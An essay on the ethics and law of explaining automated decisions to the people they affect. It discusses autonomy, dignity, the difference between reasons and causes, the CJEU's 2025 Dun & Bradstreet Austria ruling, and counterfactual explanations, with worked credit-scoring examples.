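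More detail might have helped Carmen Arroyo contest the refusal, so the real case also involves practical agency. To set that aside, suppose the explanation reaches her only after her son has settled elsewhere, when she can no longer appeal or use the information. She still has to decide what to think about what happened. Perhaps her son had done something she didn't know about, or the manager was prejudiced, or the program had treated a withdrawn charge as conclusive and ignored that he could no longer commit a crime. She might reasonably feel ashamed in the first case and angry in the others, though at different people. Without an explanation, she can't tell which response fits the facts.

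Rubel and colleagues support this claim with the philosopher Thomas Hill's argument that even a kind lie that changes nothing a person does can be an affront to her autonomy, because it prevents her from understanding her own situation. They extend the argument from deception to withholding information. This extension needs some defence, because a liar interferes with a person's beliefs, while a company that withholds information only fails to improve them.

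Jongepier and Keymolen (2022), in *Explanation and agency*, make a similar extension with two conditions. The missing knowledge must matter to beliefs or goals important to the person's identity or way of life, and somebody else must be responsible for the person's lack of it. Not being told that a roundabout is closed fails the first condition because the loss is trivial, and not knowing about Higgs particles fails the second because nobody is to blame. The lack of information from CrimSAFE about Mikhail Arroyo meets both.

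The two kinds of agency also call for different information. In Wisconsin, a man named Loomis appealed his prison sentence because the court had consulted a risk score from COMPAS, a proprietary program. Practical agency mostly supports giving details to his lawyers, who could use them in an appeal. Cognitive agency supports telling Loomis himself that such a program played a role, how well it predicts reoffending and which factors led to his sentence. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the courts respected his cognitive agency, largely because the trial court had given its own reasons for the sentence. If that is right, an institution can sometimes respect a person's cognitive agency even if the program's workings stay secret.

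### A means to autonomy or a part of it

Vaassen states that the argument about GOV-1 shows only that transparency has instrumental value, as a means of supporting autonomy. The same goes for practical agency, where information is valuable because of what a person can do with it. In both cases, a substitute could provide much of the same benefit. For example, a well-informed adviser who told the student which courses to take, but never why, would give her much of what she lacks.

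No adviser can understand Carmen Arroyo's situation for her. Understanding it is an exercise of cognitive agency, so if autonomy includes cognitive agency, her understanding has constitutive value as part of her autonomy. But the screening company could only give her information, which is a means to understanding. She could exercise her cognitive agency just as well if she learned the same facts from a journalist. The claim that the company would still have wronged her by staying silent therefore needs a further argument about what it owes her.

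Jongepier and Keymolen's position is harder to classify. They call knowledge and understanding necessary conditions of deliberative agency, the ability to form judgments and plans based on one's own reasons. A necessary condition need not be a part; oxygen, for example, is necessary for deliberation but isn't part of it. But a patient's knowledge of why a doctor recommends surgery can become one of her own reasons for agreeing to it, so that knowledge is more like a part of her deliberation than oxygen is.

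### When knowledge is unwelcome or changes nothing

Some people would rather not know why an institution turned them down. Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025), in *Safeguarding Autonomy*, point out that people give up some autonomy whenever they let a service act for them, and that the aim is to be able to decide when and how to do so. On this view, declining an explanation can be an autonomous choice. *Justifiability and AI* suggests an arrangement that would suit such people, at least for moderately important decisions, in which anyone may apply for a justification but institutions don't provide one automatically.

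People can choose whether to ask for information only if they know there is something to ask about. Rubel and colleagues note that US law lets some background-check companies leave people unaware of a check if the companies follow strict procedures to keep their information complete and current. Someone who has never heard of a check hasn't chosen to remain ignorant of its result. People also have a claim to this information even if most of them are indifferent to it. Similarly, doctors have to inform patients about a treatment even though few patients refuse it once informed.

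Vaassen's argument can apply even to factors that nobody can alter. Suppose that GOV-1 counts a serious childhood illness against applicants. A student can't change her medical history, but if she learns about the rule at eighteen, she can train for another career. Her claim to the information would depend on cognitive agency alone only if she learned about the rule too late for it to affect any of her plans.

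Knowing how a system works doesn't always give people control over it. If the government filled its jobs by lottery and said so, everyone would understand the system, but nobody could improve their chances. Some models may also have no robust patterns to report, because each result depends on a fragile combination of details. In that case, Vaassen's premises instead support the conclusion that institutions shouldn't use the model for life-changing decisions.

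Lara (2025), in *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems*, accepts that opacity erodes autonomy in principle, but argues that a lack of explanations may sometimes be justified. One reason to agree is that autonomy also depends on what people receive. A patient who gets the right treatment from an opaque system may have many more years to pursue her goals than one who gets the wrong treatment with a clear explanation. This reason is weaker for GOV-1, because people spend years preparing for careers, as few could for a diagnosis, and secrecy wastes some of that effort.

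Vaassen, like Rubel and colleagues, also allows other considerations to outweigh the claim to information. Vaassen's examples, which resemble the worries about Vredenburgh's right, are that publishing the rules may mainly help people who are already well off and that requiring reasons that laypeople can follow may lead to worse decisions.

### Whether machines should explain more than people do

Jongepier and Keymolen argue that people have the same right to an explanation whether a human or a machine makes the decision, though many find an unexplained decision more troubling when it comes from a machine. They say no decision is purely automated, because people choose the training data, set the thresholds and decide to use the system. People also happily let software pick songs and routes for them. If an overworked doctor phones a patient to say he needs heart surgery and explains nothing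 further, the patient has the same complaint he would have about a program. The problem is more noticeable with machines because people usually understand them less well than they do one another.

Jongepier and Keymolen think that people affected by an important decision usually want to know the reasons for it, not its causes. But the job applicant in Vaassen's example needs to know the causes too. A hiring committee may sincerely cite weak references while unconsciously marking down people with foreign-sounding names, and its stated reasons would leave out the pattern she most needs to know about.

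The best-known objection to holding AI to a higher standard of transparency than people also rests on doubts about stated reasons. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that the standard for AI is unrealistically high, possibly because people overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. A judge who gives reasons doesn't reveal the mental processes behind them, and may not know what those were. Zerilli and colleagues would ask machines for the same kind of account, in terms of something like beliefs and aims, rather than details of their design. The magazine *The Psychologist* reports on research that similarly concludes that people delude themselves about how well they understand human decision-makers.

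An experiment by Johansson and colleagues shows how unreliable human explanations can be. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters then secretly handed them the other picture and asked them to justify their choice. Most didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

Some philosophers reply that giving a reason also commits a person to acting on it. In follow-up studies, participants who chose again tended to pick the face they had defended, not the one they had originally preferred. A loan officer who says she refused someone because of a short credit history will face criticism if she ignores credit history next week, so her explanation may become true of her later decisions even if it was false of the first. A separate tool that explains a credit model does not influence the model's later decisions in this way. The officer's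 commitment helps an applicant plan, because she can rely on the stated reason when she reapplies, but it doesn't tell her why the officer refused her the first time. The contrast is also less sharp for a language model that explains one decision and then makes another in the same conversation, because its explanation is then part of its input.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard on other grounds. Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, which killed 189 people. The aircraft's automatic stability system relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the system pushed the nose down. Saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct this leaves out the design fault that let a single bad sensor cause a disaster. Engineers can often inspect and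 change an algorithm's design, which nobody can readily do with a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that this control makes people more responsible for what algorithms do, and so justifies a higher standard for algorithms by default, though other considerations may override it.

The example is convincing about what engineers and crash investigators should know, but it doesn't show that a rejected applicant has a stronger claim against a machine than against a committee. She needs to know the stable patterns in either case. These may be easier to find in a machine, because an auditor can submit the same application a thousand times with one detail changed, which a committee would not tolerate. Zerilli and colleagues agree that important decisions should be as transparent as is feasible without undue burden, so both sides could accept that machine decisions should sometimes be more transparent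 than human ones simply because they can be.

A legal argument on Verfassungsblog is that decisions by public authorities should still be held to the existing human standard. An agency would remain fully responsible for a decision however it had reached it, and people could question the agency about it in ordinary language. But its officials would have to find out what the AI system had responded to, or they would be giving applicants reasons for a decision they didn't understand themselves.

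## Dignity and being owed reasons

If the screening company wronged Carmen Arroyo by staying silent, even though a journalist could have told her just as much, the wrong must lie in how the company treated her rather than in what she failed to learn. People often call this kind of wrong an affront to dignity. They mean, roughly, that others have to answer to her and the company acted as if it didn't. Lawyers argued about this idea long before anyone applied it to AI.

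### Hearings that change nothing

In the 1976 case Mathews v. Eldridge, the US Supreme Court considered whether the government must hold a hearing before stopping a man's disability benefits. The Court weighed how much the benefits mattered to him, how far a hearing would reduce the risk of a mistake, and what hearings would cost. By this reasoning, in a hypothetical case where a wrongful cut-off costs a claimant $10,000, a hearing that lowers the chance of one from 5% to 3% is worth up to $200, and a hearing that wouldn't change the decision is worth nothing.

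The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw criticised this calculus, and in a 1981 article he sought a "dignitary" theory of due process. On such a theory, procedures matter partly because of how they treat the people who go through them. An official who cuts off a man's benefits without listening to him treats him disrespectfully, even if everything in his file is true. Buijsman brings a similar idea into the AI debate by quoting Meyerson and Mackenzie, who think defendants should have a chance to speak "even if this is not necessary to reach the right result".

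Listening to people and giving them reasons are different things, so an argument for one is not automatically an argument for the other. A judge can hear a defendant for an hour and then say only "guilty", and a company can explain every refusal by letter without having listened to its applicants.

### Three arguments that unexplainable systems dehumanise people

*Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?* (Colaner, 2022) is directly about explanations. Colaner accepts that they serve fairness, trust and accountability, but argues that they are also valuable for their own sake, because systems nobody can explain can dehumanise people. There are three independent arguments for this, from participation, from knowledge and from actualization. One can reconstruct all three in the same form, though Colaner's own premises may differ:

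1. Treating someone as a person means leaving room for a certain human capacity.
2. An institution that decides by an unexplainable system leaves no room for it.
3. So the institution dehumanises her, whatever it decides.

| Argument | The capacity | Why the system leaves no room for it |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Taking part in decisions about oneself by offering and answering reasons | She can't answer considerations that nobody can state |
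| Knowledge | Understanding what happens in one's life | Nobody can tell her why this happened |
| Actualization | Developing one's powers of reasoning and choice by using them | A bare verdict gives those powers nothing to work on |

The two phone companies from the beginning provide a test. They make the same decision about every applicant, but only company A explains its refusals. Suppose again that the woman will never reapply and has no use for an explanation.

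The argument from participation then seems weak, because A's letter arrives after the decision. If the applicant can't appeal, the letter doesn't let her take part in anything. If she can appeal but no appeal could ever succeed, A is only pretending to let her take part, which may be more insulting than silence. A defender could reply that participation requires only that the company be open to a good answer. A might be ready to change its mind but never have received an answer that gave it reason to. The two companies' decisions would still match, but only A would have treated its applicants as people who might have something to say.

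Knowledge is still worth having under this test, but A's letter is only one way to get it, as in Carmen Arroyo's case. The argument from actualization is the least convincing of the three when applied to a single decision. A woman who reasons all day about her work, her family and politics doesn't lose the ability to reason because one phone company sent her a one-line message. The argument is stronger if unexplained decisions determine her job, housing and medical care for decades.

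Even if all three arguments succeed, they don't quite establish Colaner's conclusion that explanation is more than a means. A jailer who withholds food dehumanises a prisoner, but food is still valuable as a means to staying alive. Colaner would also have to show that giving reasons is itself part of treating a person properly.

### A duty that runs both ways

Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, approach the question through duties instead of goods. They take from Korsgaard the idea that a moral duty has authority over both the person who owes it and the person who claims it. One person can hold another to French law only if it applies to them both. Similarly, when a small business owner demands that a bank judge her application on its merits, she has to accept that the bank's employee could demand the same of her if they swapped places.

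On this view, both parties must therefore be able to share reasons and be alike enough to change roles. An AI system can't be a party to such a relationship because it doesn't justify its actions by moral norms as people do, isn't vulnerable as they are, and will never need a loan. The duty stays with the bank employee who uses the system. If she approves its recommendation without knowing what supports it, the only reason she can give the applicant for the decision is that the AI recommended it. Brand and Nannini think she has then stopped acting as an agent and become a tool of the system.

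Explanations help her avoid this because they let her adopt the system's grounds as her own or reject them. Brand and Nannini therefore describe explainable AI as having instrumental moral value. In their view, the relationship between the two people is what matters, and the explanation helps to sustain it.

Suppose two employees refuse the same applicants on a system's advice, but one considers the grounds for each refusal and the other just clicks "accept". On this view, only the first has done her duty, even though applicants couldn't tell the difference from the results. This may require too much. The second employee might have thought carefully about the system's record and concluded that it judges better than she does. That is her own reason, and she could share it with an applicant. People rely on laboratory tests in the same way. The better objection is that she could give every applicant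 the same answer. If she were an applicant, she might accept "the system is usually right" as a reason for a decision about a phone contract, but not about her home.

### What remains when the decisions are the same

Company A's procedure could still seem better than B's because of some benefit that the example has failed to remove. One candidate is protection from what *Hidden Risks* (Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann, 2025) calls "hermeneutic harm", which people suffer when they can't make sense of what has happened to them. B's applicants are at greater risk of it. But this protection doesn't depend on who provides it, and explanations of AI systems can't always provide it. Rebera and colleagues argue that the risk would remain even if engineers solved every problem of opacity.

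Two variations help separate the information from the act of giving it. In the first, B stays silent, but a hacker publishes its files and the woman reads a full explanation there. She now knows everything A would have told her, but B still hasn't answered her. In the second, B writes her a letter as good as any of A's, and the post office loses it. She learns nothing, yet it would be odd to say that B disrespected her.

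If these reactions are sound, the company owes her a readiness to answer, and it answers her by giving the explanation. No outsider can do this on the company's behalf, any more than a stranger can apologise for it. Answering her would then have constitutive value, because it would be part of respecting her. This also makes choosing an unexplainable model look different from an accident in the post, because the company gave up its ability to answer before anyone had asked.

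The reactions may be unreliable, because ordinary suspicion of silent institutions may again be influencing them. The variations don't prove the constitutive reading, but they make it more plausible than the claim that explanations are good in themselves, since the hacker's explanation seems to lack just what the company's would have had.

### Explained, correct and still degrading

A full explanation doesn't guarantee respect. If a landlord admits to rejecting an applicant because of the applicant's religion, the admission makes the insult plainer. *Justifiability and AI* gives the example of a transparent system for ranking patients who need an organ transplant. The system weighs sensible factors properly but also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood the system would trust it less. Neither the applicant nor the patient has been given a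 good reason for the decision, and more detail about how it was made won't provide one.

Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that a decision can be correct, unbiased and explained, and still degrade someone. The argument is about serious decisions by people with special responsibilities, such as judges and doctors. When a court sentences a man to life in prison, or an insurer denies cover for a treatment that would save him, he deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what is at stake for him. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight and argues that a machine can't do it. An institution that hands the decision to a machine therefore denies him recognition respect, which means taking proper account of his standing as a person. This is true even if human experts would agree with every result. People who hand over such decisions also lose something, because they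 stop exercising their own capacity for moral judgment.

Here the test of identical decisions favours a human decision over an automated one, whether or not either is explained. Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some of these cases, and leaves the public to work out which.

However, a human decision-maker doesn't always bear the weight of a decision. A judge who hears forty cases in a morning may give none of the defendants any thought. A right to a human decision-maker could also harm people when humans and machines would decide differently. Suppose human judges wrongly imprison 30 people in every 1,000 and a machine would wrongly imprison 20. Ten more people would be wrongly imprisoned so that all 1,000 could have a human judge, and each of those ten has a complaint about dignity too. Susienka's argument is more persuasive where the machine's advantage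 is small, or where a person can use the machine's advice and still make the decision.

### Whether "dignity" is the right word

*Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* (Rueda, Ausín and colleagues, 2025) argues that people use the word "dignity" too loosely. The EU's AI Act mentions dignity six times without defining it. Writers have appealed to dignity both to defend care robots for old people and to oppose them.

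Dignity is a difficult term partly because it has several meanings. Status dignity depends on a person's rank, manners or merits, and she can lose it. Intrinsic dignity belongs to every human being and nobody can take it away, so the claim that an algorithm threatens it is puzzling. Rueda and colleagues suggest reading this claim charitably, to mean that the algorithm's users treat someone as if she had no dignity. They also think people often say "dignity" when they mean something more specific, such as equality, autonomy or harm, and should name that concern instead.

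Green (2025), in *Is Dignity a Bad Idea for AI Ethics?*, replies that the way to deal with a complicated word is to clarify it. Green adds that dignity helps to protect people from atrocities through its use in human rights law, and that critics should have a tested replacement before they discard it. The point about the law is fair, but Green overstates the disagreement. Rueda and colleagues object mainly to unspecific uses of the word, and Green also wants people to define and qualify it.

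Kadioglu Kumtepe and Riley (2024), in *Digital Dignity*, take a position in between. They call dignity an idea with great moral force and no clear content, and grant that many of the digital rights people base on it could reduce to equality. They keep the word because it connects questions about regulation with people's experience of being on the receiving end. For example, a state that uses someone's data without her explicit consent to judge whether she qualifies for basic support may diminish her status as an equal, apart from any effect on her well-being. (They use "status dignity" for this equal standing, while Rueda and colleagues use the same phrase for rank.)

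If we apply the critics' advice to company B, the complaint is that B acts as though it need not answer to the woman. Equality among applicants isn't at issue, because B is silent towards all of them. Neither is autonomy in the sense of planning, because she has no plans that the information could affect, and the example rules out further harm. We can state the complaint without the word "dignity", so the argument doesn't depend on the word. An argument about dignity that can't be restated this way probably has little content.

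### Causes and the reasons people act on

If an institution owes people reasons, it matters whether explanation tools can provide them. Motivating reasons, the considerations people act on, can differ from the normative reasons that Vredenburgh wants institutions to give. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) describe someone who eats spinach because he wrongly believes it is a good source of iron. The iron is his motivating reason, but it isn't a normative reason, because spinach isn't a good source.

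A cause need not be a reason of either kind. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) quotes an example from the philosopher Maria Alvarez, in which John punches Peter for betraying him. John's knowledge of the betrayal helps explain the punch, but his reason for punching Peter is what Peter did, not a fact about his own state of mind.

Baum and colleagues think an AI system can have motivating reasons in a loose, functional sense. A piece of information counts as the system's reason if it plays the right part in producing the output, whether or not the system is aware of anything. They want systems to explain their outputs by giving these reasons, to help people like Herbert, an imagined personnel manager. Herbert thinks a candidate called April deserves a place on the shortlist, but the system ranks her low. If it gives no explanation, he can only guess whether he or the system is right, which makes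 it hard to hold him responsible for his decision.

An explanation would let Herbert find out why he and the system disagree about April. He may have overestimated her work experience, which he can check. Or he and the system may have the same facts but weigh them differently. In one version of the example, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system disregards the degree and counts the bribe against April, while Herbert, who has few scruples, thinks a rich and well-connected family would be an asset to the firm.

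Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues against Baum and colleagues, and against Zerilli, who has defended a similar view. Theories about what it is to explain an action by someone's reasons fall into two main families, and Graff thinks explainable AI tools don't provide such explanations under either.

On causal or dispositional theories, a motivating reason is grounded in a state of the agent that helps bring about the action. The agent must also see that reason as counting in favour of the action, and it is unclear how an opaque model's internal states could amount to such an attitude. On interpretative theories, a reason explanation presents the decision favourably from the decision-maker's point of view. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer further questions accurately, such as why a particular consideration mattered, and the decision-maker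 must have recognisable beliefs and concerns. Opaque models and the tools that explain them don't meet these conditions.

Suppose a tool's output shows that an applicant's postcode lowered her score. If a loan officer had marked her down for it, she could ask why a postcode should matter. The officer might say that many borrowers there default and the bank wants to avoid losses. The tool can only show again that a different postcode would have raised the score. Graff concludes that such outputs are better understood as causal explanations, and that calling them reasons may raise false expectations and lead people to rely too much on these systems.

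The risk is realistic because people readily see purposes in machines. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) applies this to self-driving cars, and notes that people start explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires very early in childhood. Language models make this more tempting because they will answer any number of questions about why a consideration mattered. Fluent answers meet Graff's condition only if they are also accurate, and experiments on models' stated reasoning give reason to doubt that they are.

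It may not matter much to Herbert whether the information that moved the ranking is called a reason, as Baum and colleagues would call it, or a cause, as Graff would. He needs to know what the information was so he can judge for himself whether it was a good ground. April's position is different if the firm owes her reasons. If the firm writes "we rejected you because of your degree", it implies that somebody thought the degree counted against her. If nobody did, the firm has presented a cause as a reason.

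Taylor argued earlier that the case for a right to explanation is often a case for being given reasons, which automated systems can hardly provide. Downes, who summarises the paper on a personal website, quotes its comparison of demanding reasons from such systems to the mistake of blaming a tree for dropping a branch on a car. Downes objects that people don't work the way the argument assumes either. Still, people can answer for a decision afterwards by defending it, withdrawing it or apologising for it, even if they are wrong about why they first made it.

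### Reasons from the institution

If Graff is right, April should put her questions to the firm. A tree has no purposes, but the owners of a hiring system do. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of what people affected by algorithmic decisions need to know, makes this point with an alarm clock. We can explain why it buzzes by saying that a circuit closed, or by giving its owner's purpose, which is to have enough time before work.

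The people in an institution who decide to buy a system, choose what it predicts and let its output settle a case can have reasons for those choices, which they can defend or change. *Justifiability and AI* argues that people subject to automated decisions have a right to a justification, not an explanation, and that those responsible are blameworthy if there isn't one. In its example, an algorithm places a patient called Tom low in the queue for a kidney. Telling him which inputs lowered his position would not justify it. The hospital should be able to say how badly he needs the organ compared with others, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and that his race played no part.

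The paper compares this to an appeal, where a higher court reviews whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and doesn't try to discover what the judge was actually thinking. But the paper also concedes that evidence of a bribe would matter. This exception is important because if a hospital may offer any good reason that fits the result, it can put Tom low in the queue out of prejudice and find a respectable argument later. He would have a justification for his position, but the hospital wouldn't have answered him honestly.

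So the reasons an institution gives must be the ones it acts on, and causal explanations are again useful for checking this. A bank may sincerely cite credit history when its model relies on postcodes, like the phone company's in the earlier example. If tests reveal this, the bank has to change the model, or admit that it judges people by where they live and try to defend that. The tests don't supply the bank's reasons, but without them the bank may not know whether its stated reasons are the real ones.

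### How people experience unexplained decisions

Psychologists have tested whether people value giving their views even when doing so can't affect the result. In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, an experimenter set goals for participants. Some gave their views beforehand, some only after the experimenter had announced the goals, and some not at all. Participants who spoke too late to change the goals thought the procedure was fairer than those who never spoke did, but less fair than those who spoke beforehand did. People may therefore want a hearing largely for the influence it gives them, but apparently they want it for other reasons too.

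Early studies of algorithms found similar concerns but less clear benefits from explanation. Binns and colleagues named a 2018 paper after a participant's objection to "reducing a human being to a percentage". Their experiments compared several styles of explanation for decisions on matters such as loans and insurance. The style made a difference mainly when people saw more than one, and no style was clearly best. The experiments compared explanations with one another, so they provide little evidence on whether giving an explanation is better than giving none.

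In 2019 Lee and colleagues studied a program that divided goods among the members of a group. Telling people what standards of fairness the program followed did not, by itself, make the division seem fairer. Showing them how it had reached the result made the division seem fairer to some and less fair to others. Letting the group adjust the division together made it seem fairer throughout. Buijsman cites this study as evidence that people also care about fair procedures when algorithms make the decisions. Its results support giving people a say more than giving them an explanation.

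More recent work suggests one reason explanations may disappoint. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, report that people ask why an outcome is right as well as how the system produced it. Most technical tools were not designed to explain why an outcome is right. People who want a justification but receive a list of influential inputs may understandably feel that their question has not been answered.

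Whether someone feels disrespected does not settle whether they were wronged. A man may feel humiliated by a fair refusal that came with honest reasons. A woman who has come to expect contempt from officials may feel nothing when they ignore her, but they still wrong her. A company can also make people feel respected while disrespecting them, for instance by sending a warm letter that contains a false explanation. Feeling disrespected still matters, because it is a harm that institutions can reduce and a sign that something may be wrong. But whether an institution owes someone an answer depends on its relationship to that person and on what it did, and a survey of people's feelings can't determine that.

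## What European law says a person must be told

European Union law already requires institutions to explain some decisions, though philosophers disagree about why they should. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer called CK in the court papers. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On February 27, 2025, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell CK.

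### A refusal over €10 a month

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything it hadn't already told her. It had sent her a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court held that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet sent her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided the company had already complied, so CK challenged that decision in a Vienna court.

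According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the score the company had sent CK showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to pay €10 a month. She had no way to find out why the two differed.

The Vienna court asked an expert what Dun & Bradstreet would have to disclose. The expert listed the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different people got the same value. The expert said the company should also provide a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information. The court then asked the CJEU whether EU law required all of this.

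### From meaningful information to a right to an explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can at least contest the decision, give her point of view and demand that a human being step in. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

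In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the CJEU rejected the argument that a credit agency only supplies a number and another company makes the decision. As the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) explains, a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise the phone company might have to give an explanation it couldn't provide, while the agency that could explain the score wouldn't have to. In its 2025 judgment, the court didn't discuss whether losing a €10 contract is a significant enough effect, so the judgment is only weak evidence that the law covers such small decisions.

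The GDPR uses the word "explanation" once, in an introductory passage that isn't binding. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wrote in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that the regulation contained no legally binding right to one. The CJEU has since held that Article 15 provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result. The Court's main argument was that people can't fully use their right to contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. This argument treats explanation as a means of contesting decisions, which is close to the accountability that Vredenburgh's moral right to explanation is meant to protect. It doesn't rely on the idea that withholding an explanation is disrespectful.

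### What the company has to explain

Under the judgment, a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using someone's personal data to reach a particular result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people would understand neither. The complexity of the process does not excuse a company from explaining it.

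The expert's list would therefore have been a poor explanation on its own. A statistician could have used the formula and CK's values to recalculate her score, but CK might still not have known what had counted against her. The Court ruled only that sending someone a formula doesn't fulfil the duty to explain, not that companies may always keep their formulas secret.

The words "actually applied" effectively require explanations to be faithful. A readable rule about credit history would not be enough if the model in fact used postcodes. If the Vienna court confirms that CK's two results differed, Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it arrived at the one that counted against her.

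CK would find it harder to tell whether such an explanation was true. The Vienna court had worried that a company could send people false information if it knew nobody could check it. The CJEU pointed to her separate right to see her personal data, including any credit profile the company had created about her. She could use that data to find a wrong address or the missing assessment, but she couldn't tell from it whether the company had described its method honestly. Other people's scores might have helped, but those are their personal data, so the CJEU left it to a data protection authority or a court to examine such material and decide how much of it she could see.

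### Who decides what is a secret

The same procedure applies to trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would compromise a company's business or trade secrets. The CJEU held that a member state can't decide the matter in advance with a general rule like this. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and may order the company to disclose all or part of it. The balancing should not leave the person with no information.

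Suppose Dun & Bradstreet claims that the weight it gives each factor is secret. An authority could look at the weights and decide that CK needs to know that her age and address lowered her score, and which mattered more, but not the exact numbers. She would have to trust the authority's judgment, much as the public has to trust an auditor who works in confidence. But unlike an AI developer with a voluntary auditor, the company could not choose the authority or withdraw its access.

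Arthur Cox advises companies to prepare simple explanations so that they never need to disclose technical details. This gives companies a good reason to explain themselves clearly, but it also lets them choose what to simplify, and a customer satisfied with a simple account won't ask an authority to check it.

The CJEU interprets EU law but doesn't decide the dispute itself, so the Vienna court had to determine what Dun & Bradstreet must still tell CK.

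### Finding the nearest favourable case

The CJEU did suggest that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and colleagues had proposed as a way to explain a decision without describing the inside of the model. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000 and would have offered her one if her income had been £45,000.

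To find such a statement, let *x* be the applicant's data and *f* the model. The task is to find the *x*′ nearest to *x* for which the decision *f*(*x*′) is favourable. Engineers train many models by holding the data fixed and adjusting the model's weights until its predictions fit. Here they hold the weights fixed and adjust the data, looking for the *x*′ that minimises

*λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

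where *y*′ is the score the applicant needs and *d* is the distance between her real data and the altered data. The first term penalises an *x*′ that misses the target. The program raises *λ*, which makes missing the target more costly, until *x*′ comes close enough.

A small example can be worked by hand. A lender calculates

score = 0.5 × income in thousands of euros − 4 × missed payments

and approves anyone who scores at least 10. An applicant with an income of €30,000 and two missed payments scores 15 − 8 = 7, so the lender refuses her.

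| | Income | Missed payments | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her real data | €30,000 | 2 | 15 − 8 = 7 | Refused |
| Higher income | €36,000 | 2 | 18 − 8 = 10 | Approved |
| Fewer missed payments | €30,000 | 1 | 15 − 4 = 11 | Approved |

The lender can truthfully tell her that it would have approved her if her income had been €36,000, or if she had missed one payment instead of two.

Which of these is nearer to her real data depends on how the lender measures distance. If it compares the numbers in the formula, income has to change by 6 and missed payments by 1, so the answer about missed payments is nearer. If it records income in tens of thousands, income has to change by only 0.6, so the answer about income is nearer, even though the applicant and the rule are the same.

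Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that factor typically varies. They measure this with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between people's values and the median value. If the deviation is €8,000 for income and one for missed payments, a €6,000 change in income has a distance of 0.75 and a change of one missed payment has a distance of 1, so the income change is nearer. If the lender's customers have more similar incomes and the deviation is €4,000, the income distance rises to 1.5 and the missed-payment change is nearer. The explanation an applicant gets would then depend on who else was in the lender's data.

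A program can also produce nonsense. If it treats missed payments as a continuous quantity, its answer may be that the applicant should have missed 1.25 payments, which would give her exactly 10 points. Wachter and colleagues ran into similar problems with a small neural network trained to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. With a crude measure of distance, the program changed one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at about 4. With the weighted measure, it left her grade average unchanged and raised her exam score from 18.3 to 34.9.

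### Choosing between true answers

Better mathematics can rule out impossible answers, but which of the possible ones the lender should give depends on what the applicant needs the explanation for. If she wants to plan, a higher income may be a realistic goal, whereas she can't undo a missed payment. (The answer about missed payments would still help if the lender stopped counting old ones after a few years.) But if one of her two missed payments is a clerical error, the answer about missed payments would lead her to it. If she were told only about income, which would be just as true, she might spend years trying to earn another €6,000 that she didn't need.

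Wachter and colleagues, like Vaassen, would therefore often give people several options. But a long list is hard to use, and with 20 factors there are 190 pairs that could be changed together.

The law school model also shows that counterfactuals can provide evidence of discrimination. For each of the two Black students in the test, the program changed the student's race as well as the exam score. According to one explanation, the student would have received an average prediction if they had scored 33.5 on the exam and been white. A student can't act on this, but it is good evidence that the model's predictions depended on race. However, an explanation that leaves race out is not evidence that race made no difference, because a counterfactual mentions only some of the factors on which a decision depends.

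For the same reason, one counterfactual may not be enough to comply with the judgment. The answer about income leaves out missed payments, for which the applicant lost eight points. Yet the CJEU requires companies to let people understand which of their data went into a decision, and its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people should understand how the company used the data. The lender would be more likely to comply if it listed both factors, said whether each one helped or hurt the applicant, and gave both counterfactuals.

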